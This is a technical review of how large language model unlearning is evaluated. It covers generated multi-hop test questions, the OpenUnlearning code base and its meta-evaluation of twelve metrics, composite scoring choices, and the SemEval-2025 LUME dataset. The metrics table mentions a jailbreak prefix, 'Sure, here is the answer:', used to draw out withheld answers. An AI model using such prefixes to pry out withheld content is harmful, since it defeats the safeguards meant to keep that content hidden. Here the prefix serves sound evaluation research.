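To check whether their questions cover what older benchmarks test, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o mini match each question from those benchmarks to a fact in the graph. They found matches for 78% of RWKU's forget probes and 66% of TOFU's questions. They counted a match even if the graph contained only part of an answer, such as one of several books by an author.

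TOFU's target model has learned nearly all of the answers, so most of the uncovered third of the questions must be about facts that the model knew but did not mention. This way of collecting knowledge filters out questions about facts the model doesn't know, but it has no step for adding known facts that the model left out.

The generated questions also rank the methods much as the older tests do. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.87 for forgetting and 0.75 for retention on RWKU. On TOFU it was 0.79 for forgetting and 0.58 for retention (ignoring a minus sign that arises because a higher forget quality on TOFU means more forgetting). A researcher who only wants to know which method forgets most would therefore learn little from building a graph.

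Shah and colleagues' own comparison with RWKU doesn't support their claim that fixed tests give an illusion of success. After unlearning, eleven of the twelve methods scored higher on RWKU's forget probes than on the generated questions. The average was about 38 on RWKU and 27 on the generated questions. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because RWKU gives partial credit for overlapping words, but RWKU clearly did not make the methods look better than the new test did. RWKU already includes aliases, reversed questions and other adversarial variations, so the criticism applies better to benchmarks that contain only direct questions.

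### Other ways to build linked questions

The earliest multi-hop unlearning test, in *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), used a fixed set of facts. It adapted MQuAKE, a collection of linked Wikidata facts that other researchers had made to study how to edit a model's knowledge. A multi-hop question belonged to the forget set if any fact in its chain did. After NPO with retain training, Llama 3.1 8B could still supply the correct answer to 66.8% of the direct questions, down from 99.2%. On the multi-hop questions, the figure fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

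A correct final answer to one of those questions does not prove that the model still has every fact in the chain. The questions may therefore fail less often than the direct ones, even though most of them depended on just one forgotten fact. One question asks for the continent of the country where a French team's sport originated. Choi and colleagues expected the country to be France. The original model named the United Kingdom but still gave the right final answer, "Europe". With so few continents to choose from, such a question is a poor test of whether the intermediate facts are gone.

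Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops a model should forget, since almost all knowledge is connected in some way. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard, under which a fact is forgotten only if a capable outsider could no longer work it out from what the model still knows. A model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" would fail if it still knew that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

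They selected 200 target facts for each model from YAGO3-10, a large public knowledge graph, and used the same graph to look for supporting facts up to three links away. For each candidate, the model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and the probabilities of the three answers give the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(p_yes · log₂ p_yes + p_no · log₂ p_no + p_unknown · log₂ p_unknown).

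A fact counts as known if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy H is at most 1. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.57, so the fact is included. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.49, so it is left out.

OpenAI's o4-mini then acts as a judge. It sees only the supporting facts and their uncertainty, and rates from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from them. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

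(rating before − rating after) / rating before.

If the rating drops from 5 to 4, for example, the method scores 0.2. Wei and colleagues compared the judge with three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. Some disagreements arose because the students made errors, as a graph of 50 to 100 facts has more paths than a person can easily follow.

In most settings, including the supporting facts lowered a method's effectiveness by at least 20%. These percentages can exaggerate the difference when a method had little effect to begin with. The effectiveness of training on random labels fell by 74% on Llama, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The effectiveness of one version of NPO that removed many facts fell by 15%, from 0.690 to 0.585.

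Even a retain model that had never read that Mount Fuji is a volcano could fail this stricter test, because it would still know about the crater. The test makes sense for a secret that nobody should be able to reconstruct, but for an ordinary deletion request, passing it would mean deleting true facts that nobody asked to remove. Wei and colleagues exclude the supporting facts from their control questions, so their utility score would not show that loss.

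*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the form of the reasoning by turning facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter novels into six patterns of multi-hop question. GPT-4o writes each question without naming the intermediate fact. A second language model breaks the question down to check that it follows the intended steps, and another checks that it has only one answer.

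The table illustrates the patterns with the invented botanist Tilda Marrow, who was born in Bergen and wrote a book called *Northern Ferns*. The numbers come from the benchmark's own questions on Llama 3.1 8B. They give the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so a negative number means that accuracy rose. The attention shifting method trains the model to pay less attention to the important words in the forget data.

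| Pattern | Example | Gradient ascent | Task vectors | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where was Marrow born? | 72.0 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | In which country was Marrow born? | 82.8 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule applied to a case | Which dialect would Marrow's birthplace lead you to expect? | 76.7 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Other description | Where was the author of *Northern Ferns* born? | 69.1 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
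| Shared property | What do Marrow and Edvard Grieg have in common? | 74.7 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | If Marrow was not born in Oslo or Turin, where was she born? | 33.3 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning backwards | Everyone born in Oslo has a file there, and Marrow has none. What follows? | 88.6 | 27.6 | −43.9 |

No pattern is hardest for every method, so a builder who chose just one would favour some methods over others. The results also limit what one can conclude from the steady rise in *The Unlearning Mirage*, because across six methods and three models, chain questions leaked more than direct ones in ten of eighteen combinations and less in the other eight.

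Some patterns may test logic more than memory. In one published example, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that "Entity X" won't, and the model has to say what follows. A model that had never come across Harry Potter could conclude that Entity X is not a student of Dumbledore. Running the questions on a model without the relevant knowledge would show how many have this flaw.

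### When the forget set does not match what the model knows

A person who asks a company to delete their data can't see what the model has learned about them, so the request may omit things the model knows and include things it doesn't. If unlearning removes only the facts in the forget data, the model will still be able to answer many questions about other facts. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this.

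They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three equal groups. They taught the model the first two groups but not the third. One unlearning request covered only the first group, and the other covered the first and third. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Facts | Before unlearning | Request with known facts only | Request with unknown facts added |
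|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the unlearning request covered only known facts, the model's recall of the omitted facts about the same authors declined hardly more than its recall of facts about other authors. The forgetting did not spread to other facts about the same person, and the decline on the omitted facts was mostly due to general damage to the model.

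Adding unknown facts to the request barely improved the forgetting but did much more harm to the model's knowledge of the other authors. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers that the model already considers unlikely, so an unknown fact can cause a large change to the weights even though there is nothing to remove. Kim and colleagues found that these changes overlapped heavily with the ones that affect retained knowledge. The harm was smaller in the model's written answers, where the ROUGE score for the other authors was 0.640 with the first request and 0.609 with the second. A run with extra known facts in place of the unknown ones would have shown how much of the damage came from the longer request alone.

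In TOFU's standard setup, the forget set is exactly what the builders taught the model, so the benchmark can't reveal either problem. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on invented facts can add this test with little extra work by leaving some taught facts out of the forget data and adding some untaught ones.

Kim and colleagues' remedy resembles the graph in *The Unlearning Mirage*, but it produces forget data instead of test questions. They prompt the model for all its information about a person, split the answers into single facts, ask follow-up questions, and discard answers that the model does not repeat consistently. For the 20 authors, this produced 300 questions. By a strict count, 43% of them matched a fact the model had been taught, and together they recovered 38% of the taught facts. RWKU's method for writing forget data produced 4,000 questions, of which 26% matched, and recovered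 16% of the taught facts. The strict count is somewhat harsh because it gives no credit when several short answers together cover one long one.

The benefit was smaller for real people. For the first ten people in RWKU, gradient ascent with the new forget data lowered the score on direct questions from 0.065 to 0.060 and raised the neighbour score from 0.347 to 0.354. Refusal training lowered the direct-question score more, from 0.525 to 0.368, but also lowered the neighbour score from 0.529 to 0.488.

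A benchmark should not draw both the forget data and the test questions from the same set of model answers. A fact missing from those answers would be missing from both, and the unlearning would look successful even if the model could still produce that fact. Questions from an independent source, such as Wikipedia for famous people, would cover some of these facts.

### Fresh questions or comparable scores

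Generated questions suit a company that has to check whether its own model has forgotten a particular person. No fixed benchmark will contain that person, but questions can be generated from whatever the model knew about them. These questions are also harder to train on than a published list, although a developer can use the same public software to generate similar ones and train on those.

The approach works less well for obscure or technical knowledge. Shah and colleagues point out that a model answers inconsistently about specialist subjects like those in WMDP, so an incomplete graph may result more from the questioning than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Their framework also needs human help when the forget set and retain set overlap. To apply it to MUSE's books, they had to select targets from MUSE's own questions and add the ten names that the novels mention most often.

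The Unlearning Mirage does not resolve a contradiction in that experiment's results. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on MUSE's utility questions, as a ruined model would, but between 66% and 84% on the generated retention questions, so at least one of the two tests does not measure whether the model still works.

The main difficulty is comparing scores between papers. Each run produces a different graph, and the filter selects different questions for each model, so a model that knows more may get more obscure ones. Scores also vary by chance. A score of 27% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so another draw could easily give 23% or 31%. Comparisons within one paper are safer because every method starts from the same target model and answers the same questions.

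Unlearning results are already hard to compare. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes LLM unlearning research as fragmented, with different evaluations in different benchmarks and no agreement on which are best. Papers can also use the same name for different metrics. Wei and colleagues introduced an "Unlearning Effectiveness Score" that uses a judge's rating of whether someone could still infer the unlearned fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), which removes a fact by cutting the paths of other facts that lead to it, reports a score with the same name, but it measures how far the model's confidence in those paths has fallen.

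A fixed set of multi-hop questions avoids the variation between runs. *GONE* (2026) takes its facts from Wikidata and has a language model write two- and three-hop questions that must not contain the answer. Researchers can then test every model on the same questions, except those it could not answer before unlearning.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches, reporting results on a fixed set for comparison with other papers and using generated questions to look for leaks that the fixed set misses. If they publish the graph and the questions with the score, others can run the same test on a new method. Building the graph several times would show how much the score varies from one graph to the next, and this is practical because each graph takes no more than about 2,000 model calls per person.

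## OpenUnlearning: a shared code base that also tests the metrics

In 2024, a researcher who wanted to test one unlearning method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP had to adapt it to three separate code bases. In early 2025, Vineeth Dorna, Anmol Mekala and colleagues, including Pratyush Maini of the TOFU team, released a shared code base that now runs all three. Their paper, *OpenUnlearning*, describes the software and uses it for a meta-evaluation, a test of the metrics on models whose knowledge is already established.

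TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each had their own software, which made results hard to compare. RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and none of them included UNDIAL, a method that trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the answer it should forget. NPO had one formula in TOFU experiments and another in MUSE, so two papers could report results for "NPO" after testing different formulas. TOFU users couldn't run MUSE's privacy test, and MUSE users couldn't easily run the general exams that accompany WMDP.

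### Modules and configuration files

OpenUnlearning treats each dataset, model, unlearning method, metric and stress test as a separate module. A stress test changes a model after unlearning to see whether the knowledge comes back. Each module has a handler and a configuration file. The handler is the module's Python code, which the developer registers under a name. The configuration file is a short text file that gives the handler's name and settings.

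A user can run an experiment with one command that names the configuration files to combine, without editing the code that runs it. Several modules can share a handler. For example, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's research papers are both continuous text, so one handler can load either, with a different configuration file for each.

Adding gradient difference, one of the methods that Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU, would take four steps.

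1. The researcher writes a class that extends the standard training class in Transformers, a widely used library, and replaces only the function that computes the loss (the quantity that training reduces). The new function returns −γ · (loss on forget data) + α · (loss on retain data).
2. They register the class under a name, such as "GradDiff".
3. They write a configuration file with that name, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and values for γ and α.
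4. They run the command with the name of the method, the benchmark, and the forget and retain sets.

An existing data module supplies the forget and retain examples together, so the researcher doesn't have to write code for that. For a method that changes how the weights are updated, rather than the loss, the researcher replaces a different function of the same class.

A metric is a function instead of a class. The paper's example, a function that computes ROUGE, takes the model, the test data and the settings for generating answers, and returns a score for each question and the average. The example's configuration file applies the function to passages from MUSE's books, with answers of up to 128 tokens. A second configuration file that points to TOFU's questions makes the same function a TOFU metric.

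But the settings can change what a metric measures. The example uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which penalises extra words in an answer, while TOFU originally used recall, which ignores them. Two papers could therefore use the same code and both report "ROUGE" scores that aren't comparable, though a reader with the configuration files could see the difference.

A metric may also be unsuitable for a new dataset even though it runs on it. MUSE's factual questions have answers of a few words, so word overlap mostly measures whether the model gives the right fact. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and the developers warn that the same metric may mainly reward a model for repeating the sentence pattern.

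### What the developers and others added

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of the project's documentation from June 2025 with a dated list of changes.

| Month in 2025 | Main additions |
|---|---|
| February | The code base replaces TOFU's original software |
| March | RMU, instructions for contributors and a community leaderboard |
| April | Extraction Strength, exact memorisation and six membership inference tests |
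| May | WMDP, a library of general exams, UNDIAL and AltPO |
| June | The paper and more than 450 public models |

*OpenUnlearning* has nine unlearning methods in the June preprint, 11 in the documentation from the same month and 13 in the version at the NeurIPS conference in December. Outsiders wrote some of the additions. In their conference slides, the developers mention more than five such contributions, over 400 GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity on the site that hosts the code) and over 100 copies made by other programmers. MUSE's page now directs users to OpenUnlearning.

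Moving a metric between benchmarks sometimes required new data. MUSE's privacy measure compares the forget set with similar text that the model has never seen, and TOFU had no such text. The developers therefore generated more invented authors, using the TOFU team's prompts and version of GPT-4. They also replaced TOFU's older target models with new ones based on Llama 3, in three sizes, and trained the matching retain models. An experiment on the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

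The public models include about 400 unlearned ones, so researchers can test a new metric without running any unlearning. This may be the most useful part of the release, because producing those models takes far more computing than scoring them.

Researchers were still building on the code in 2026. *Less is More* (2026) added its method, which needs little of the data that is to be forgotten, to OpenUnlearning in May and compared it only with methods already there. Comparing methods within one repository rules out differences caused by separate implementations, but it leaves out any good method that the repository lacks. In September, Yu and colleagues still described the toolkit as having 13 methods and 16 metrics, the same totals as in the conference version.

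### Sixty models with known training

A low score on forget questions can mean that the model has lost the facts or that the metric failed to detect them. To distinguish between the two, the developers trained 60 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. All 60 learned the facts about 180 of TOFU's invented authors, and half also learned the facts about the other 20.

| Additional training data | Does the model learn the target facts? |
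|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Yes |
| The same questions with reworded answers | Yes |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Yes |
| None | No |
| The same questions with wrong answers | No |
| Biographies of real celebrities | No |

For each row, the developers used five learning rates and saved the model after five and after ten passes through the data, which gave ten models.

The models trained on wrong answers are a particularly useful control because they learn the names and the style of the answers but not the facts. Suppose one has learned that the invented botanist Tilda Marrow was born in London instead of Bergen. Asked for her birthplace, it would write "Tilda Marrow was born in London" and get a ROUGE score of 0.83. If a metric can't distinguish this model from one that has learned the correct answer, it is measuring style rather than knowledge of the fact.

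Faithfulness is how well a metric separates the two groups. The developers measure it by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs. ROUGE has a faithfulness of 0.79, so it puts about 710 of them in the right order. A metric that gave random scores would order about 450 correctly.

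### Extraction Strength

The metric that did best overall, Extraction Strength, measures how much of the correct answer a model must see before it can complete the rest word for word. If the answer y has |y| tokens and the model needs at least the first k of them, then

Extraction Strength = 1 − k / |y|.

Take the answer "Tilda Marrow was born in Bergen" and count each word as one token. The table shows three possible results.

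| Model | Words it must see | Extraction Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole answer unaided | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Needs "Tilda Marrow was born in" to produce "Bergen" | 5 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Continues with "London" even then | 6 of 6 | 0.00 |

The model that says London scores 0.83 on ROUGE but 0 on this metric, which gives no credit for a sentence that ends with the wrong city. This strictness probably explains much of the metric's success.

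The score also depends on where the fact appears in the answer. If the answer were "Bergen is where Tilda Marrow was born", a model with no information about her might complete the sentence after "Bergen is" and score 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. Benchmark builders who plan to use Extraction Strength should therefore put the fact near the end of the answer. The metric also checks only the most likely continuation, so it would miss a fact that appears in one in twenty sampled answers.

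### Does a good result last?

The second requirement is robustness. If a metric indicates that a model has forgotten the facts, it should still do so after a slight change to the model. The developers tested this on the models they had unlearned with eight methods at many settings. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, since nobody would use those, and models that still retained the facts according to the metric being tested.

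One stress test lowers the numerical precision of the weights to 4 bits, which reversed some of the results on MUSE. This adds no information, so a score that rises afterwards suggests that the facts were in the model all along. With scores arranged so that higher means more knowledge, the metric's robustness to lower precision is

Q = min(1, score before / score after).

If a score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, Q is 0.80. (The paper's text labels the two scores the other way round, which would reward the rise it is meant to penalise, so this is presumably a slip.)

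The other stress test, relearning, trains the model on the forget set again for one pass. Here the score should rise, because any model would learn something. The question is whether it rises faster than in a retain model, which really is seeing the facts for the first time:

R = min(1, retain model's gain / unlearned model's gain).

If the retain model goes from 0.20 to 0.50 and the unlearned model from 0.20 to 0.80, R is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50.

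The formula compares gains instead of final scores, so it can mislead when a method forgets too much. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score to zero, below the retain model's 0.20, and relearning raises both models to 0.50. R is then only 0.60, although both models finished with the same score. Some of the metrics' apparent fragility may come from cases like this.

The developers also tried a third stress test, which reads the model's answers from one of its middle layers. Almost every metric got a perfect robustness score, mainly because the answers produced this way were so poor. The developers therefore left this test out of the final ranking.

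### The twelve metrics

The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of Q and R. Using a harmonic mean prevents a useless metric from ranking first. For example, a metric that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Lower precision (Q) | Relearning (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
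| Extraction Strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE with paraphrasing | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (ZLib) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
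| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding text. The jailbreak prompt is the phrase "Sure, here is the answer:", which is meant to draw out an answer the model would otherwise withhold.

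Three of the four membership inference tests separated the two groups very well, but their results changed a lot when the precision of the weights fell. This matters for MUSE because its privacy measure relies on Min-K. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric, but it often indicated forgetting in models that then relearned the facts unusually fast. The probability of a paraphrased answer had excellent results on relearning but was the least faithful metric. The developers conclude in their slides that no metric is truly faithful or robust.

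Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models per group, an AUC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if all 60 models were independent, and they aren't, because each training run supplied two of them. The test can therefore distinguish Extraction Strength from plain ROUGE with some confidence, but not an AUC of 0.92 from one of 0.95.

The stress tests also used a slightly different set of unlearned models for each metric, because the developers removed those that the metric had not counted as unlearned. A metric that readily indicates forgetting is therefore tested on more doubtful cases. That seems fair, since those are the cases in which a user would be misled, but it means the scores in the robustness columns are not all based on the same models.

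*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that handle images as well as text, and a different metric came first. It tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different benchmark, which covers people's profiles. BLEU, which counts short word sequences that an answer shares with the correct one, came first with 0.95, and ROUGE-L rose to second place with 0.92. ROUGE-L's robustness to relearning was 0.96, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE in the original test. The truth ratio was third in both studies, and Min-K++ was last in both.

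Chen and colleagues did not include Extraction Strength, so their results don't contradict its first-place ranking. But anyone who dropped ROUGE because of the original table would have lost one of the best metrics for the second set of models. The model, dataset and kind of input all changed at once, so it is unclear which made the difference. A benchmark builder who needs to rely on a metric should probably repeat the test on their own data, which requires training a few dozen models with and without the target facts.

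### The choice of average changes the winner

The developers also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They adapted the scoring procedure from the 2025 SemEval competition and gave each method three scores between 0 and 1.

- **Forgetting** combines Extraction Strength, exact memorisation, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer, each subtracted from 1 so that higher means less knowledge.
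- **Privacy** measures how close the model's results on four membership inference tests are to the retain model's.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish, relative to the target model.

The composite score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. The table adds the arithmetic mean, calculated from the same published figures, and the harmonic mean without privacy.

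| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
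| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Target model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers, and the two "Idk" methods train it to say "I don't know". GradDiff stands for gradient difference.

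By harmonic mean, SimNPO is first and GradDiff is last. By arithmetic mean, SimNPO is still first but GradDiff rises to second. As in TOFU's model utility, the smallest score dominates the harmonic mean:

SimNPO: 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3 / 5.7 = 0.53

GradDiff: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 3 / 336 = 0.01

GradDiff's privacy score contributes 333 of the 336 in the last line. The method unlearned so aggressively that the model shows far less familiarity with the forgotten authors than a retain model would, and no forgetting or utility score, however high, can make up for that. In the arithmetic mean, the same privacy score lowers GradDiff's result by at most a third of a point, and its forgetting score of 0.97 nearly makes up the loss.

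The target model's row is a good argument against the arithmetic mean. A method that did nothing would score 0.37 with the arithmetic mean, just behind IdkNLL, because the model's utility would be intact, but it would score zero with the harmonic mean. However, the harmonic mean exaggerates differences among very low scores. Doubling GradDiff's privacy score from 0.003 to 0.006 would roughly double its composite score, although both values mean that the privacy test failed completely.

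Leaving out privacy turns the order almost upside down, with GradDiff first and SimNPO sixth. The retain model shows what is wrong with that ranking. By the same formula it scores 0.47, which puts the model that defines perfect unlearning behind six of the eight methods. (The paper's own table repeats the three-part score of 0.58 in this row.)

The cause is the forgetting score, which keeps rising as a model's accuracy on the forgotten material falls below the retain model's. The retain model scores only 0.31 because it can guess parts of many answers, so SimNPO's 0.32 is almost exactly what a perfect method should get. Scoring forgetting by closeness to the retain model, as the privacy score already does, would stop rewarding excessive forgetting.

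Xu and colleagues report that privacy rankings vary with the data, the model, the unlearning method and the design of the attack. Using four different membership tests could therefore change the composite ranking, and the harmonic mean would magnify the effect of any very low result.

### Tuning

Rankings also depend on how thoroughly researchers tune each method's settings. The developers say they allowed 27 trials per method, for example three learning rates combined with three values of each of two other settings. The settings listed in the appendix give 27 combinations for five of the methods, but only 24 for SimNPO and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL.

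For each method, OpenUnlearning kept the version with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. It left out privacy because measuring it requires a retain model and unseen data of the same kind, which a company with a real deletion request wouldn't have. This is realistic, but the selection rule favours versions that forget too much, and the final ranking, which includes privacy, then penalises them for it. GradDiff's very low privacy score may partly reflect this mismatch, and a gentler version of the method might have ranked higher.

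In ordinary machine learning, tuning on test data is a mistake because the aim is to do well on data nobody has seen yet. The developers argue that unlearning is different because the facts to be forgotten are known in advance, so a company may check them as often as it likes before releasing the model. This is reasonable for the facts themselves but less convincing for the wording of the questions, since the company can't know how people will ask about those facts later.

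The developers concede that different ways of ranking give very different results and that researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use for tuning and which for the final comparison. They leave the ideal procedure to others but have released all the unlearned models so that anyone can rank them again.

Chen and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for their image-and-text models, with robustness as the third score instead of privacy. GradDiff tied for first place with MIP-Editor, a method that edits selected neurons, at 0.647. Recalculating their results with the harmonic mean leaves MIP-Editor first at 0.61 but moves GradDiff to fifth at 0.59. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of mean.

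A larger problem is that the composite score barely separates the target model, which has forgotten nothing and scored 0.622, from the retain model, which represents perfect unlearning and scored 0.638. Three methods scored higher than the retain model. When only 0.016 separates no unlearning from perfect unlearning, a lead of 0.01 between two methods is hard to interpret, whichever average is used. A benchmark builder can check for this by calculating the composite score for the target and retain models before publishing it.

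### Shared frameworks for other kinds of model

Image classifiers are much smaller than language models, so their benchmarks can be broader. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) combines 23 methods, six kinds of unlearning request and 11 metrics. One of the methods is retraining, which is feasible because the main dataset has only 50,000 small images.

They also checked 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers from 2019 to 2024 to see whether others could repeat the experiments. Of these, 28 provided code, 15 had experiments but no code, and six were purely theoretical. Only 12 of the 28 gave full instructions for setting up the code, running it and changing the settings. A shared code base helps with this, because a method that works in it has to run on someone else's data.

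MUBox varies the forget set more than OpenUnlearning does. A user can ask to remove some images from one class, some from every class, or a whole class. They can also ask to remove the images that are easiest or hardest for the original model to predict, or "poisoned" images, which an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave. Even methods that had won competitions did well on some requests and badly on others. OpenUnlearning compares methods on a single forget set of 20 authors, so its ranking might also change with a different choice of authors.

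However, MUBox took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it instead of retuning them. A method may therefore have failed on a new kind of request only because its settings were unsuitable. OpenUnlearning's approach requires more computation but tests each method more fairly. The two projects agree that no single metric is enough.

More recent frameworks follow a similar design. *ERASE* (2026), for recommender systems, has set places in its code for adding datasets, models, methods and kinds of request. It also publishes retrained models, so researchers testing a new method only have to run the unlearning. *SUPREME* (2026), for image models, measures how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one in weights, outputs and accuracy. Two models count as agreeing when they give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. An unlearned model therefore doesn't score higher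 for knowing less than the retrained one, which avoids the flaw in OpenUnlearning's forgetting score. However, the comparison requires a retrained model every time.

### The limits of sharing code

A shared code base also passes on the flaws of the benchmarks it contains. In OpenUnlearning, models can still partly answer WMDP's questions from the options alone, and TOFU's fictitious authors still share patterns that let a model guess. The developers corrected one flaw in their own TOFU experiments by using paraphrased questions, because the original benchmark tests models on the questions they were trained on. They also cite Thaker and colleagues' criticism that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress, and accept that the division into forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny.

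Yu and colleagues object that OpenUnlearning, like the benchmarks in it, tests the model through one output channel and counts unlearning as successful when nothing leaks there. They are right about deployed systems that search documents and call tools. The objection applies less well to the meta-evaluation, which uses relearning and lower numerical precision to find knowledge that the usual output doesn't reveal. But a user who runs only the standard metrics doesn't get these checks. The developers recommend the stress tests for a final check before release, because the tests require extra computing and access to the weights.

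The meta-evaluation also uses only one small model and one dataset. The 30 models trained on the target facts learned them in a short round of fine-tuning on question-answer pairs or biographies. The results could differ for facts learned in pretraining, which may have appeared in hundreds of documents. WMDP and RWKU test facts of this kind. The developers say their findings need to be extended to other set-ups.

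Finally, scores can change between versions of the software. When new metrics arrived in April 2025, the documentation told users to download the reference results again straight after updating, so that they would match the latest metrics. The target models changed as well, and so did at least one definition. In TOFU, the truth ratio R divides the probability of wrong answers by that of the right one, so a low value means that the model knows the fact. The meta-evaluation instead uses

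right / (right + wrong) = 1 / (1 + R),

so a high value means that the model knows it. With the earlier figures for Tilda Marrow, the target model's truth ratio changes from 0.50 to 0.67 and the retain model's from 1.10 to 0.48. A reader who compared an old paper with a new one without noticing this would conclude the opposite of the truth.

The ready-made scripts for running older methods can also make comparisons misleading. According to the documentation, these scripts use default settings, and researchers should tune their methods before adding results to the leaderboard. A paper that compared a tuned new method with the untuned scripts would make the new method look better than it is. Researchers can prevent most of these problems by reporting the exact version of the code, publishing their configuration files, and stating how many settings they tried for each method, including the older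 ones.

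## Reporting results: the SemEval-2025 score and fuller formats

OpenUnlearning adapted its composite score from a 2025 task in SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. The task was to remove sensitive documents from a language model. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. To rank the submissions, the organisers reduced each one's results to a single number.

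In an earlier contest, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some training photographs from a model that estimates people's ages. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's score, which combined utility with a measure of forgetting based on a formal definition of unlearning. The SemEval organisers considered a statistical comparison with retrained models infeasible for language models, so they scored the models' answers instead.

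### LUME's documents and questions

The competition's dataset, LUME (LLM Unlearning with Multitask Evaluations), contains three kinds of document.

| Kind of document | To forget | To keep | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 199 | 194 | The language model Mixtral, given random genres, names and places |
| Biographies of invented people | 203 | 202 | Mixtral, given random personal details |
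| Biographies of real people | 295 | 294 | Wikipedia |

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented stories because a model can also learn about Harry Potter, the subject of MUSE's books, from Wikipedia and social media. Each invented person has a birth date, a phone number, an email address, a home address that doesn't exist and a US Social Security number from a range the government never issues. The real biographies were already in the published training data of OLMo, an open model. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, with one billion and seven billion parameters, until both had memorised all the documents.

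The benchmark tests the model on each document in two formats. In the completion format, the model is given the document up to a random point in its second half and has to continue it. The score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the continuation and the real text. In the question format, the model has to give a short answer that exactly matches the correct one, ignoring capitalization. There is one question for each story and each real person, and five for each invented person. The benchmark has 3,007 questions and 1,387 completions in total.

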